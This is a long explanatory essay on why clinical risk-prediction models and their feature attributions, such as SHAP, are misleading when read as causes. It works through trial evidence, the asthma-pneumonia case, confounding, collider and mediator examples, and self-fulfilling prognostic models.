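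ILLUMINATE alone can't settle whether HDL protects the heart, because the drug's other effects could have hidden a benefit. Genetic evidence avoids this problem. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) studied people who had inherited a variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. If HDL were protective, they should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else. HDL is therefore probably more of a marker than a cause, at least when measured only by its level in the blood.

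The third example comes from intensive care, where patients with high blood glucose are more likely to die. In 2001, a trial in one Belgian hospital found that keeping glucose within the normal range with insulin reduced deaths, and many units began doing the same. NICE-SUGAR (2009) tested the practice in 6,104 patients in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Doctors aimed for a glucose level of 81 to 108 mg/dL in one group and 180 mg/dL or less in the other.

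Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients with the tight glucose target had died (27.5%), compared with 751 of 3,012 with the looser one (24.9%). Severely low glucose, which can injure the brain and heart, occurred in 6.8% of patients with the tight target and 0.5% with the looser one. It may explain some of the deaths, although the sickest patients are also the most prone to it.

A later trial suggests that how doctors lower glucose matters. In *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, Gunst and colleagues (2023) used a computer algorithm to set insulin doses for patients with the tight target, and severely low glucose was rare. Among 9,230 patients, 10.5% died with tight control and 10.1% without it. The algorithm seems to have removed most of the harm, but tight control showed no survival benefit.

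### Why lowering blood pressure is different

Lowering blood pressure, by contrast, reduced deaths in one of the two trials that Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa pooled. In that trial, SPRINT, 155 of the 4,678 people with the lower blood pressure target died (3.3%), compared with 210 of the 4,683 with the standard target (4.5%). The investigators stopped SPRINT early because the results were so favourable, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. The other trial, ACCORD-BP, studied people with diabetes and found no reduction, with 150 deaths in the lower-target group and 144 in the standard-target group.

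The larger body of evidence is more convincing than either trial. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad et al., 2016) combined 123 trials with 613,815 participants. Each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the death rate by about 13%. The drugs in these trials work in very different ways, so it is unlikely that they all save lives through effects unrelated to blood pressure. Doctors had no comparable range of successful drugs for extra heartbeats or HDL.

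A doctor who has good evidence that a risk factor causes harm still needs evidence about the particular treatment. ALLHAT, a large American trial, stopped giving doxazosin in 2000 because participants taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as those taking an older diuretic, even though both drugs lowered blood pressure.

### "Lower the patient's weight" is not one treatment

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argue in *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008) that people can reach the same weight through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, and that these routes can have different effects on survival. They therefore object to the common practice of comparing death rates at different body weights and treating the difference as the effect of obesity. For the same reason, the question "what would this patient's risk be at a lower weight?" has no single answer.

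The argument concerns consistency, the assumption that a person who has weight w has the same outcome they would have had if someone had set their weight to w. This holds only if how the person reached w does not affect the outcome.

Suppose a group of obese people have a 20% risk of death within ten years if their weight stays the same. Losing a certain amount of weight lowers the risk to 17% if they do it by dieting and 15% if they have surgery. Others lose the same amount because of a serious illness, and their risk is 60%. If 60% of those who lost weight dieted, 20% had surgery and 20% were ill, their average risk is

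0.6 × 17% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% ≈ 25%

Weight loss appears harmful, although dieting and surgery both help. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out people who were ill, which lowers the average to 16.5%. But this average is not the figure for either treatment alone, and it would change if more people had surgery.

Knowing that a drug reduces weight is not enough to predict whether it will lower a patient's risk. In *Effect of Sibutramine on Cardiovascular Outcomes in Overweight and Obese Subjects* (James et al., 2010), 11.4% of people taking sibutramine had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 10.0% on placebo. In *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Obesity without Diabetes* (Lincoff et al., 2023), 4.3% of people taking semaglutide died, compared with 5.2% on placebo. The two trials differed in more than how the drugs reduce weight, because semaglutide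 caused more weight loss and the trials enrolled different patients.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) that obesity can have a definite effect on the body even if nobody can change weight directly. Knowing that effect would help researchers predict what a new treatment will do, once they have also allowed for its side effects. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce worried in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) that a strict demand for well-defined interventions would exclude many real causes from study. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without first deciding how people should quit.

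Another reply accepts that the routes differ and treats the result as an average over them. An estimate of 16.5% is meaningful if it refers to people who lose weight by dieting and surgery in the same proportions as the people in the data. Hernán conceded in *Does water kill?* (2016) that no intervention is perfectly specified. In his view, researchers should add detail until experts agree that the remaining vagueness makes no important difference.

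Pearl and the other critics have a good case when the question is whether obesity harms people. A clinician's question is narrower, because a clinician has to prescribe something specific. On that question Hernán and Taubman are right, and "weight", "fitness" or "nutrition" on a list of modifiable risk factors is only the name of a problem until someone specifies a treatment.

### A photograph of a face offers nothing to treat

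Some models have no input that a clinician could sensibly try to change. Indra Heckenbach and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen trained one such model on identification photographs of the faces of more than 27,000 Danish emergency patients and published the results in *Nature Communications* in November 2026. 老孙去也 (2026) reports in *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死* that the model had an AUC of 0.80 for death within 3 days and 0.77 within 30 days.

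*Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the model ranked patients better than the standard risk scores, which use vital signs, blood tests and triage level. Among patients whom staff had classed as low risk, the model also found a group with more than 13 times the risk of death, according to IT之家's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026). Such a risk may still be small in absolute terms. For example, if 0.2% of the comparison group died, a thirteenfold risk would be 2.6%.

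The model relies mostly on the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth, and also on skin colour. A pale face may reflect bleeding, and a thin one may reflect cancer, but the model produces only a score. Make-up might well lower that score without helping the patient. Pearson reports that the researchers think the model could help doctors schedule follow-up visits and adjust how intensively they treat patients. Adjusting treatment would require evidence that patients benefit, which a study of photographs and later deaths can't provide.

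### Can a model help by prompting a search?

Heckenbach suggested a more modest use, according to IT之家. A high score could prompt staff to monitor a patient more closely or order further tests. This can help even if the face is not a cause of death, provided that staff find the underlying problem and can treat it.

The value of the search depends on how many treatable conditions it finds that doctors would otherwise have missed. Suppose 5 of every 100 flagged patients have such a condition, the tests find all five, and treatment lowers each patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points. The search then prevents one death per 100 flagged patients, minus any harm from the tests. A model that flags sicker patients could prevent fewer deaths if most of them have advanced diseases their doctors already know about.

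老孙去也 raises this doubt about the Danish model, since a doctor may already have noticed that a patient looks wasted and exhausted. The preprint also suggests that staff took some photographs up to 30 days after admission, so the results may not hold for newly admitted patients.

The model is especially good at recognising heart disease, chronic lung disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, which gives doctors some idea of where to look. But treating diabetes or kidney disease mostly helps over years. To prevent a death within three days, doctors would more often need to find an infection, a blood clot or internal bleeding. AIRE's separate predictions for particular heart conditions are a better starting point, because each one points to a specific test.

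Extra searching can also fail to help when the marker is a real warning sign. An unexplained blood clot in a vein is sometimes the first sign of cancer. Carrier and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 854 patients with such clots to basic cancer screening or to the same screening plus a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis (*Screening for Occult Cancer in Unprovoked Venous Thromboembolism*). Basic screening missed four cancers and screening with CT missed five, and cancer deaths were about equally rare in both groups.

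Researchers could test the face-photograph model in a similar way, by randomly choosing which flagged patients get extra tests. They would need to count the treatable conditions doctors found in each group, as well as the deaths.

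## What goes wrong when a model's features are read as causes?

Developers often publish a list of the features, or inputs, that most affect a model's predictions. Readers can easily mistake it for a list of causes, which can be dangerous. A drug that is keeping a patient alive may be associated with a higher predicted risk, and a disease that kills people who don't get prompt care may be associated with a lower one.

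Van Geloven and colleagues explain how this happens with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects.

### A drug that appears to raise the risk

The PREDICT model estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its developers used primary care records from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes a drug to lower blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes such a drug and has a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg. Her predicted risk was 15%. When they changed only the drug input to "no", the prediction fell to 11%.

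A doctor who took this as the effect of the drug would tell her to stop taking it, although trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents deaths. The likely explanation is confounding, a misleading association between two things that share a cause. Here the shared cause is a history of high blood pressure, which leads doctors to prescribe the drug and also raises the risk of cardiovascular disease. PREDICT has no input for a past diagnosis of high blood pressure, so the drug stands in for it.

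The invented figures below reproduce the two predictions with a drug that cuts every woman's risk by a fifth.

| Group | Past high blood pressure | No past high blood pressure | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women taking the drug | 875 women at 16% | 125 women at 8% | 15% |
| 1,000 women not taking it | 100 women at 20% | 900 women at 10% | 11% |

If a woman with past high blood pressure stopped taking the drug, her risk would rise from 16% to 20%, but the model's output would fall by four percentage points because it would now be based on a healthier group of women.

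The blood pressure reading adds to the problem because it already reflects the drug's effect. A woman whose pressure is 120 on a drug is probably less healthy than one whose pressure is 120 without it. If the first woman stopped taking the drug, her pressure would probably rise, but changing only the drug input in the model leaves it at 120.

Developers can't solve this by training the model only on people who don't take the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that such a model would again give the woman a risk of about 11%, because it would learn from relatively healthy people. Using ten times as many records would make that estimate more precise but no more relevant to her. Correcting for confounding requires different methods, which a later section describes.

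### Obesity that appears to protect heart patients

Several models built on data from people with heart conditions have predicted a lower risk of death for obese patients than for others. One used records of 588,398 procedures to open narrowed heart arteries. Researchers call this pattern the obesity paradox, and van Geloven and colleagues warn doctors not to respond to it by advising heart patients to gain weight.

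One explanation is selection, the way patients came to be in the data. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who aren't obese are more likely to have some other cause, such as a dangerous gene variant. If that other cause is deadlier than obesity, obese patients will look comparatively safe.

Suppose half of 10,000 people are obese, and 10% of each half carry a gene variant that always leads to heart disease. Among people without the variant, 20% of the obese and 2% of the others develop heart disease. Among heart patients who aren't obese, 30% of those with the variant and 10% of those without it die over the next five years. Obesity adds 2 percentage points to both death rates.

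| Heart patients | With the variant | Without it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obese | 500 | 900 | 268 of 1,400 (19%) |
| Not obese | 500 | 90 | 159 of 590 (27%) |

Obesity raises every patient's risk in this example, and across the whole population there are 268 deaths with obesity compared with 159 without it. But a model trained only on heart patients would predict a lower risk of death for those who are obese.

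In the causal diagram, arrows from obesity and the gene variant both point to heart disease, so statisticians call heart disease a collider. Obesity and the variant are unrelated in the population but related among people with heart disease. That relation doesn't mean that gaining weight would change whether a heart patient has the variant.

Selection may not explain the whole paradox, because advanced heart disease can also make people lose weight. But selection is worth checking for in any mortality model, since developers nearly always start with a selected group, such as people whose doctors ordered an ECG.

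### Smoking and death from COVID-19

In 2020, Elizabeth Williamson and colleagues analysed the primary care records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom to find out which characteristics were associated with death from COVID-19. In their model, smokers died at a lower rate than otherwise similar non-smokers. They warned readers not to interpret the model causally. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took the result as evidence that smoking protected people, and France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding people at high risk.

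The model included both smoking and respiratory diseases, which smoking causes and which can lead to death. Respiratory disease is therefore a mediator, a variable on the causal path from smoking to death, and including it in the model can hide some or all of the harm that smoking does through it.

Suppose smoking kills people with COVID-19 only by giving them lung disease, and 300 of 1,000 smokers have lung disease, compared with 100 of 1,000 non-smokers. If 5% of people with lung disease die and 1% of people without it, 22 of the smokers and 14 of the non-smokers will die. But smokers with lung disease die at the same rate as non-smokers with lung disease, and the rates are also equal among people without it. A model that includes lung disease would therefore give smoking no weight, even though smoking caused eight deaths.

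One input can be a cause of another even when both were recorded on the same day. Many of the smokers, for example, had been smoking for years and already had lung disease when the study began.

Hiding the harm of smoking would make it look neutral rather than protective, so a second mechanism probably contributed, as van Geloven and colleagues also suggest. It may be selection again, because non-smokers with lung disease must have got it for some other reason, which may be more dangerous.

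In 2013, Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this kind of mistake the Table 2 fallacy. The second table of a medical paper often lists every variable in a model with a number beside it, and readers tend to assume that each number is the effect of that variable. But each effect may need a different model. Smoking causes lung disease and also kills people in other ways, so researchers have to leave lung disease out to estimate the full effect of smoking, but include smoking to estimate the effect of lung disease. A model that estimates one effect correctly may therefore give misleading numbers for the other variables in the table.

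### Why asthma appeared to protect people with pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 people admitted to 78 hospitals. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11% died. For each of seven models, no more than two patients died among the tenth of the test group with the lowest predicted risk, about 435 people.

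A program in the project that writes its predictions as readable rules produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

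Asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but it led to faster and more intensive hospital treatment, whose benefit outweighed the extra danger. Patients with asthma who were sent home would have faced that danger without the treatment.

Everyone in the pneumonia data was in hospital, so the predicted risk was r1(x), the risk with hospital care. To decide whom to send home, doctors needed r0(x), the risk without hospital care, but the data included nobody who had been treated at home.

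Suppose a patient with asthma has a 5% risk of death in hospital and a 25% risk at home, while a patient without asthma has risks of 8% and 9%. A model trained on hospital patients would rank the patient with asthma as safer to send home. Sending home 100 patients like the first would cause 20 extra deaths, compared with one for 100 patients like the second.

No patients were harmed, because the researchers noticed the rule before they used the models to guide care. The most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives every input a visible weight. Caruana and colleagues recall that the team still rejected the neural network. It had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, which the team could have corrected, but they had no way to find out what other dangerous patterns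 it had learned. The logistic regression model also linked asthma to a lower risk, but the team could see that weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of transparent model on the same 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate curves, one for each input and a few for pairs of inputs, and doctors can inspect each curve. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It again linked asthma to a lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. They proposed fixing the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

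*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that later accounts misdiagnosed the problem. The model was good at predicting how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care. The trouble came from using it to predict survival at home. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They knew that their data were not ideal, but they considered it unethical to send severely ill people home at random. They suggested a trial that would give randomly chosen clinicians access to the tool and then compare how patients fared with and without it.

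This criticism is persuasive, and it also makes the proposed repair look weaker. Deleting the asthma curve makes the model less accurate for hospital patients and still doesn't give the risk at home. In the example above, deleting it might raise the predicted risk for the patient with asthma from 5% to about 8%, when the risk at home is 25%. An expert could raise the curve instead, but couldn't tell from the hospital data how far to raise it.

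One remedy is to include people who were treated at home. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) also started from 14,199 inpatients but tested its rule partly on a group of 2,287 people that included outpatients. This is better evidence, although doctors had chosen whom to send home, presumably those who looked well enough.

### Jumps in risk at round numbers

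Asthma was easy to notice because every doctor knows that it makes breathing harder. Treatment can distort a model's other inputs in less obvious ways. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for such distortions in the same pneumonia records. They reasoned that the danger from a disease should rise smoothly as a test result gets worse, so if the death rate suddenly jumps or falls at a round number, doctors may be changing the treatment there.

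Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with creatinine, reaching 20% at 5 mg/dL and 24% at 6 mg/dL. If doctors treat everyone at 5 or above and the treatment halves the risk, patients just below 5 have a risk of about 20%, while those at 6 have a risk of 12%. A model trained on these patients would predict a lower risk for the ones with worse kidneys.

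The pneumonia data contained a similar pattern, with lower mortality among patients whose creatinine was above 5 mg/dL. Risk also rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. After adjustment for the other recorded characteristics, the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

The team then examined three decades of intensive care records from one hospital. Patients whose blood sodium was above 155 mEq/L, which is dangerously high, had a lower risk of death than those at 145, the top of the healthy range. The risk began to fall at about 150, where staff also gave more water and electrolytes. Risk also fell at very high creatinine levels. This fall was sharper in the most recent records and coincided with greater use of continuous dialysis. A hospital that used such a model to set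 priorities could move treatment away from the people who benefit from it most.

The older intensive care records showed sudden rises in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60. Those rises later became smoother, but one at 80 remains. Nobody's body changes abruptly at 80, so doctors may be treating patients differently once they reach that age.

Treatment may not explain all of these patterns. For example, people on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, which would also make high levels look safer. Risk falls where dialysis use rises, but this is also a correlation, so Lengerich and colleagues have found good places to look for a treatment effect but haven't measured one.

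### What SHAP computes

The pneumonia researchers could read the asthma rule because the program wrote it out. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees don't produce such rules, so developers often add a feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The most popular method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

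SHAP starts with the model's average prediction for a reference group of patients. It then reveals one patient's inputs to the model one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. For inputs that are still hidden, it substitutes values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. Each change depends on the order of the inputs, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

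If v(S) is the average prediction when the model has a set S of the patient's inputs, the attribution for input i is

φi = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where S contains the inputs that come before i in that order.

Suppose a simplified version of PREDICT has two inputs, smoking and the blood pressure drug. The average prediction is 8%. It is 10% when the model is given only the fact that a woman takes the drug, 12% when it is given only the fact that she smokes, and 15% when it is given both.

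| Order | Points credited to the drug | Points credited to smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Drug first | 10 − 8 = 2 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Smoking first | 15 − 12 = 3 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The two values add up to 7 points, the difference between her prediction and the average. With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million orders, so developers use shortcuts. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes one for models built from decision trees. It also reports a study in which 34 people looked at a small model that predicted disease from fever and cough, then divided the credit for its prediction for a patient who had both. The most common answer was equal shares, which is also the SHAP answer.

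### A faithful attribution can still mislead

The 2.5 points for the drug accurately describe the model, which gives higher predictions to women who take it. But a doctor might conclude from them that the woman could lower her risk by 2.5 points if she stopped taking the drug.

The doctor would be wrong even about how the model's prediction would change. If a quarter of the women in the reference group take the drug, the 12% figure for smokers is a weighted average of the 15% for those who take it and the 11% for those who don't. Changing the drug input to "no" would therefore lower the prediction by 4 points. The doctor would be even more wrong about the patient, because in the earlier example, stopping the drug would raise the risk of a woman with past high blood pressure by 4 points.

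A feature attribution "explains the model, not the world", according to *Causality in Explainable AI* from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting attribution methods, calls causal misreading "a pervasive failure". It lists three typical claims from published papers, including that raising an input by one unit changes the prediction by the size of its attribution. None of the three follows from a standard attribution method without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

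The vocabulary can add to the confusion. One common version of SHAP is called "interventional", but it changes only the numbers that go into the model, not anything about the patient.

An input can also get a large attribution because it helps the model interpret another input. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses cases in which a measurement has two causes, the disease and something unrelated to it. For example, C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with infection and also after surgery. A high level is weaker evidence of infection in someone who has just had surgery, so a model that predicts infection from CRP and recent surgery may give surgery a negative attribution, and a reader could wrongly conclude that surgery prevents infection.

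Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the method. Liu and Ungar argue in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* that explanations in medicine should be causal because people use them to make decisions. Bucur (2025) reviews versions of SHAP that use a causal diagram or estimates of how strongly one variable affects another, and recommends them when such information is available. These versions may well be better, but their results depend on whether the diagram is right, and ordinary SHAP values can't be used to check it.

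### "Change this input" is not medical advice

*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives the SHAP values for an intensive care patient whose predicted risk of death was 84%. The patient's ratio of CRP to albumin was 37.2 and contributed 0.31 to the score. Raising the patient's albumin by a quarter with an infusion would cut the ratio to about 30 and probably lower the predicted risk, but the trial of albumin in severe sepsis found no survival benefit.

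Acting on an attribution could also be fatal. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis, found that 64 studies reported some form of explanation. The inputs highlighted in these explanations included vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Patients on high doses often die because only the sickest patients need that much. If a doctor stopped the drug to lower a patient's predicted risk, the patient's blood pressure could collapse. The review also found that few studies showed how an explanation would change what clinicians do.

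A statement such as "if this input were lower, the predicted risk would be lower" only compares a model's predictions for two sets of inputs. It doesn't name a treatment, so a doctor can't act on it.

Some developers recognise this and still link inputs to treatments. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a paper on the risk of cognitive impairment, states that a high SHAP value for walking speed doesn't mean that faster walking would lower the risk. The system it describes still matches walking speed to existing recommendations. This is reasonable if trials support those recommendations for patients like these, but then the trials justify the treatment and the SHAP value adds little.

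### Do clinicians read attributions as causes?

No study appears to have tested this directly, for example by showing clinicians a misleading attribution and recording which treatment they would change. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten clinicians reviewed several kinds of explanation. The clinicians gave statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, and the published feedback praised them as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". Lowering cholesterol does reduce cardiovascular risk, as statin trials have shown, but a model that compares people with different cholesterol levels can't establish how much a given patient would gain from treatment. The statements sound causal, and at least some of the clinicians seem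 to have read them that way.

Other clinicians have noticed that an explanation of a prediction does not tell them what to do. *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* reports that when cardiologists saw the features behind a risk score, a common response was "Then what should I do?" *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* describes focus groups about mortality predictions in which several clinicians also asked for displays that emphasised what they could act on. Such requests put pressure on developers to supply instructions along with explanations.

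Clinicians can learn to read SHAP charts. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians, who interpreted SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values. The main outcomes were whether they read the values correctly and whether they felt they understood the tool better. A clinician could do well on both and still mistake the input with the longest bar for a cause and try to treat it.

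Evidence from outside medicine gives more reason for concern. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), some members of the public assumed that attributions were causal, and one person thinking about improving their health said, "you could target the biggest factors". Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model to judge which job seekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation displayed a feature that conflicted with their beliefs. The researchers suggest that the conflict drew attention away from other relevant features, so the counsellors gave the displayed one too much causal weight.

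The closest evidence about treatment comes from *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an experiment on choosing antidepressants. Clinicians chose correctly 36% of the time without a recommendation, but 26% when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation based on the patient's features. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading features as causes from the effect of the wrong recommendation itself. But it suggests that a plausible list of features doesn't protect clinicians from bad treatment advice.

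### Finding errors and suggesting hypotheses

Attributions are still useful for checking a model. To find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, a developer needs a faithful account of the model, but that account doesn't have to be causal. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* notes that explanations can reveal data leakage, in which a model has access to information that wouldn't be available when a doctor used the model.

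Transparent models have a good record of exposing such problems. Caruana and colleagues saw from the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. The people who compiled the data had apparently entered every normal or missing heart rate as zero. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the rejected neural network of the 1990s had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-writing program had found only the asthma pattern.

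Surprising attributions can also suggest questions for research. *Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a mortality model for people with severe mental illness in which a past suicide attempt was associated with a lower predicted risk of death. One possible reason is closer care after the attempt, which researchers could check by comparing how often services saw patients with and without a past attempt. Similarly, Lengerich and colleagues ask whether patients with moderately high creatinine would benefit from treatment that doctors now reserve for the worst cases, a question that a randomised trial could answer.

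Clinicians are less likely to catch errors while treating patients. A University of Michigan team asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of respiratory failure with help from an AI model, and randomly assigned half to also see its explanations (University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that a sound model improved accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model made clinicians significantly less accurate, even when they could see explanations that might have exposed the bias.

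*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* found that some clinicians' estimates improved after they saw explanations and others' got worse. DHInsights (2026) reports that explanations sometimes did more harm than good in a study of skin lesions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

Checking therefore works best before a hospital starts using a model, when developers and doctors have time to go through the features together. They also need to know how the hospitals in the data treated their patients. Someone who did not know that asthma patients went straight to intensive care could easily have accepted the rule as a medical discovery.

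## Can a high predicted risk of death justify withholding treatment?

A high predicted risk of death isn't enough to justify withholding a treatment, because the patient might be much worse off without it. Yet doctors do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores are meant to help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

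The misleading asthma rule did no harm because researchers noticed it before doctors used the models. An error that leads doctors to withhold treatment is harder to notice, because the patient may then die, as the model predicted. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that looks right because acting on it helped cause the outcome.

### How a model can harm patients and look more accurate

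Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so doctors stop giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

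In the invented figures below, there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect survival for those with the slow kind.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Alive at six months, slow tumours | Alive at six months, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

In the AUC, a pair of one survivor and one patient who died counts as half correct if the model gave both the same prognosis. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 3,500 of these correctly and ties 4,600, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or 0.60. After the change there are 10,000 pairs, of which the model ranks 4,900 correctly and ties 4,200, so the AUC is (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000, or 0.70.

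The model now appears to perform better, although 20 more people have died. The centre could have halved its use of radiotherapy without any additional deaths by giving it only to patients with fast-growing tumours.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment rule than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Their proofs cover a simple case in which a single characteristic, such as fast or slow growth, divides the patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

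Suppose doctors in this setting give a treatment only to patients with a good prognosis, although it also helps those with a poor prognosis. The AUC then can't fall. If everyone used to get the treatment, the patients who lose it are harmed, and the AUC doesn't show this. This is true however well the model predicted outcomes in past patients, so testing its accuracy at other hospitals first doesn't protect patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually strong treatment effects.

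A model's AUC can also fall when using the model helps patients. Suppose a hospital has two equal groups of untreated patients, with death rates of 50% and 30%. It uses a model to identify the first group and gives them a new drug that cuts their death rate to 35%. The drug saves 15 of every 100 people who take it, but the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.53 because the two groups' death rates are now closer. A hospital that judged models by AUC would keep the radiotherapy model and stop using this one.

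A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
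| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using this table only to look for past harm from models that hospitals introduced without a proper test. Even this will often be difficult, because most hospitals treated some patients in each group, and the AUC can change when the mix of patients changes.

### Why a model that stays calibrated has changed nothing

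In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have shown that 30% of patients with fast tumours survived, not the 50% the model predicted. The centre might conclude that the model was out of date and retrain it on the new data. The retrained model would correctly predict 30% survival, which would seem to give doctors an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns of this kind of cycle, in which a model changes treatment and the treatment changes how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes. Many experts recommend updating models routinely to keep them accurate, but this can make a harmful treatment policy permanent.

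Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a model that is calibrated on past patients and that doctors then start using to decide whom to treat. They prove that it stays calibrated only if, in each group, the treatment stays the same or has no effect. A calibrated prediction equals the group's death rate, so if using the model changes that rate, the old prediction no longer matches it. A model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after has not changed either group's chance of survival, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless for treatment decisions.

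The proof applies to two groups, each with its own predicted risk. In a larger model, many different patients share the same predicted risk, and a new treatment rule could save some of them and kill an equal number of others. The model would stay calibrated, so good calibration after a hospital starts using a model doesn't prove that nobody was harmed. Poor calibration can even be welcome if fewer people died than the model predicted.

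### Withdrawing life support in intensive care

Predictions of death can be self-fulfilling even without an AI model. In intensive care, doctors often withdraw life support, such as a ventilator, from patients they expect to die, and those deaths go into the records that developers use to train models.

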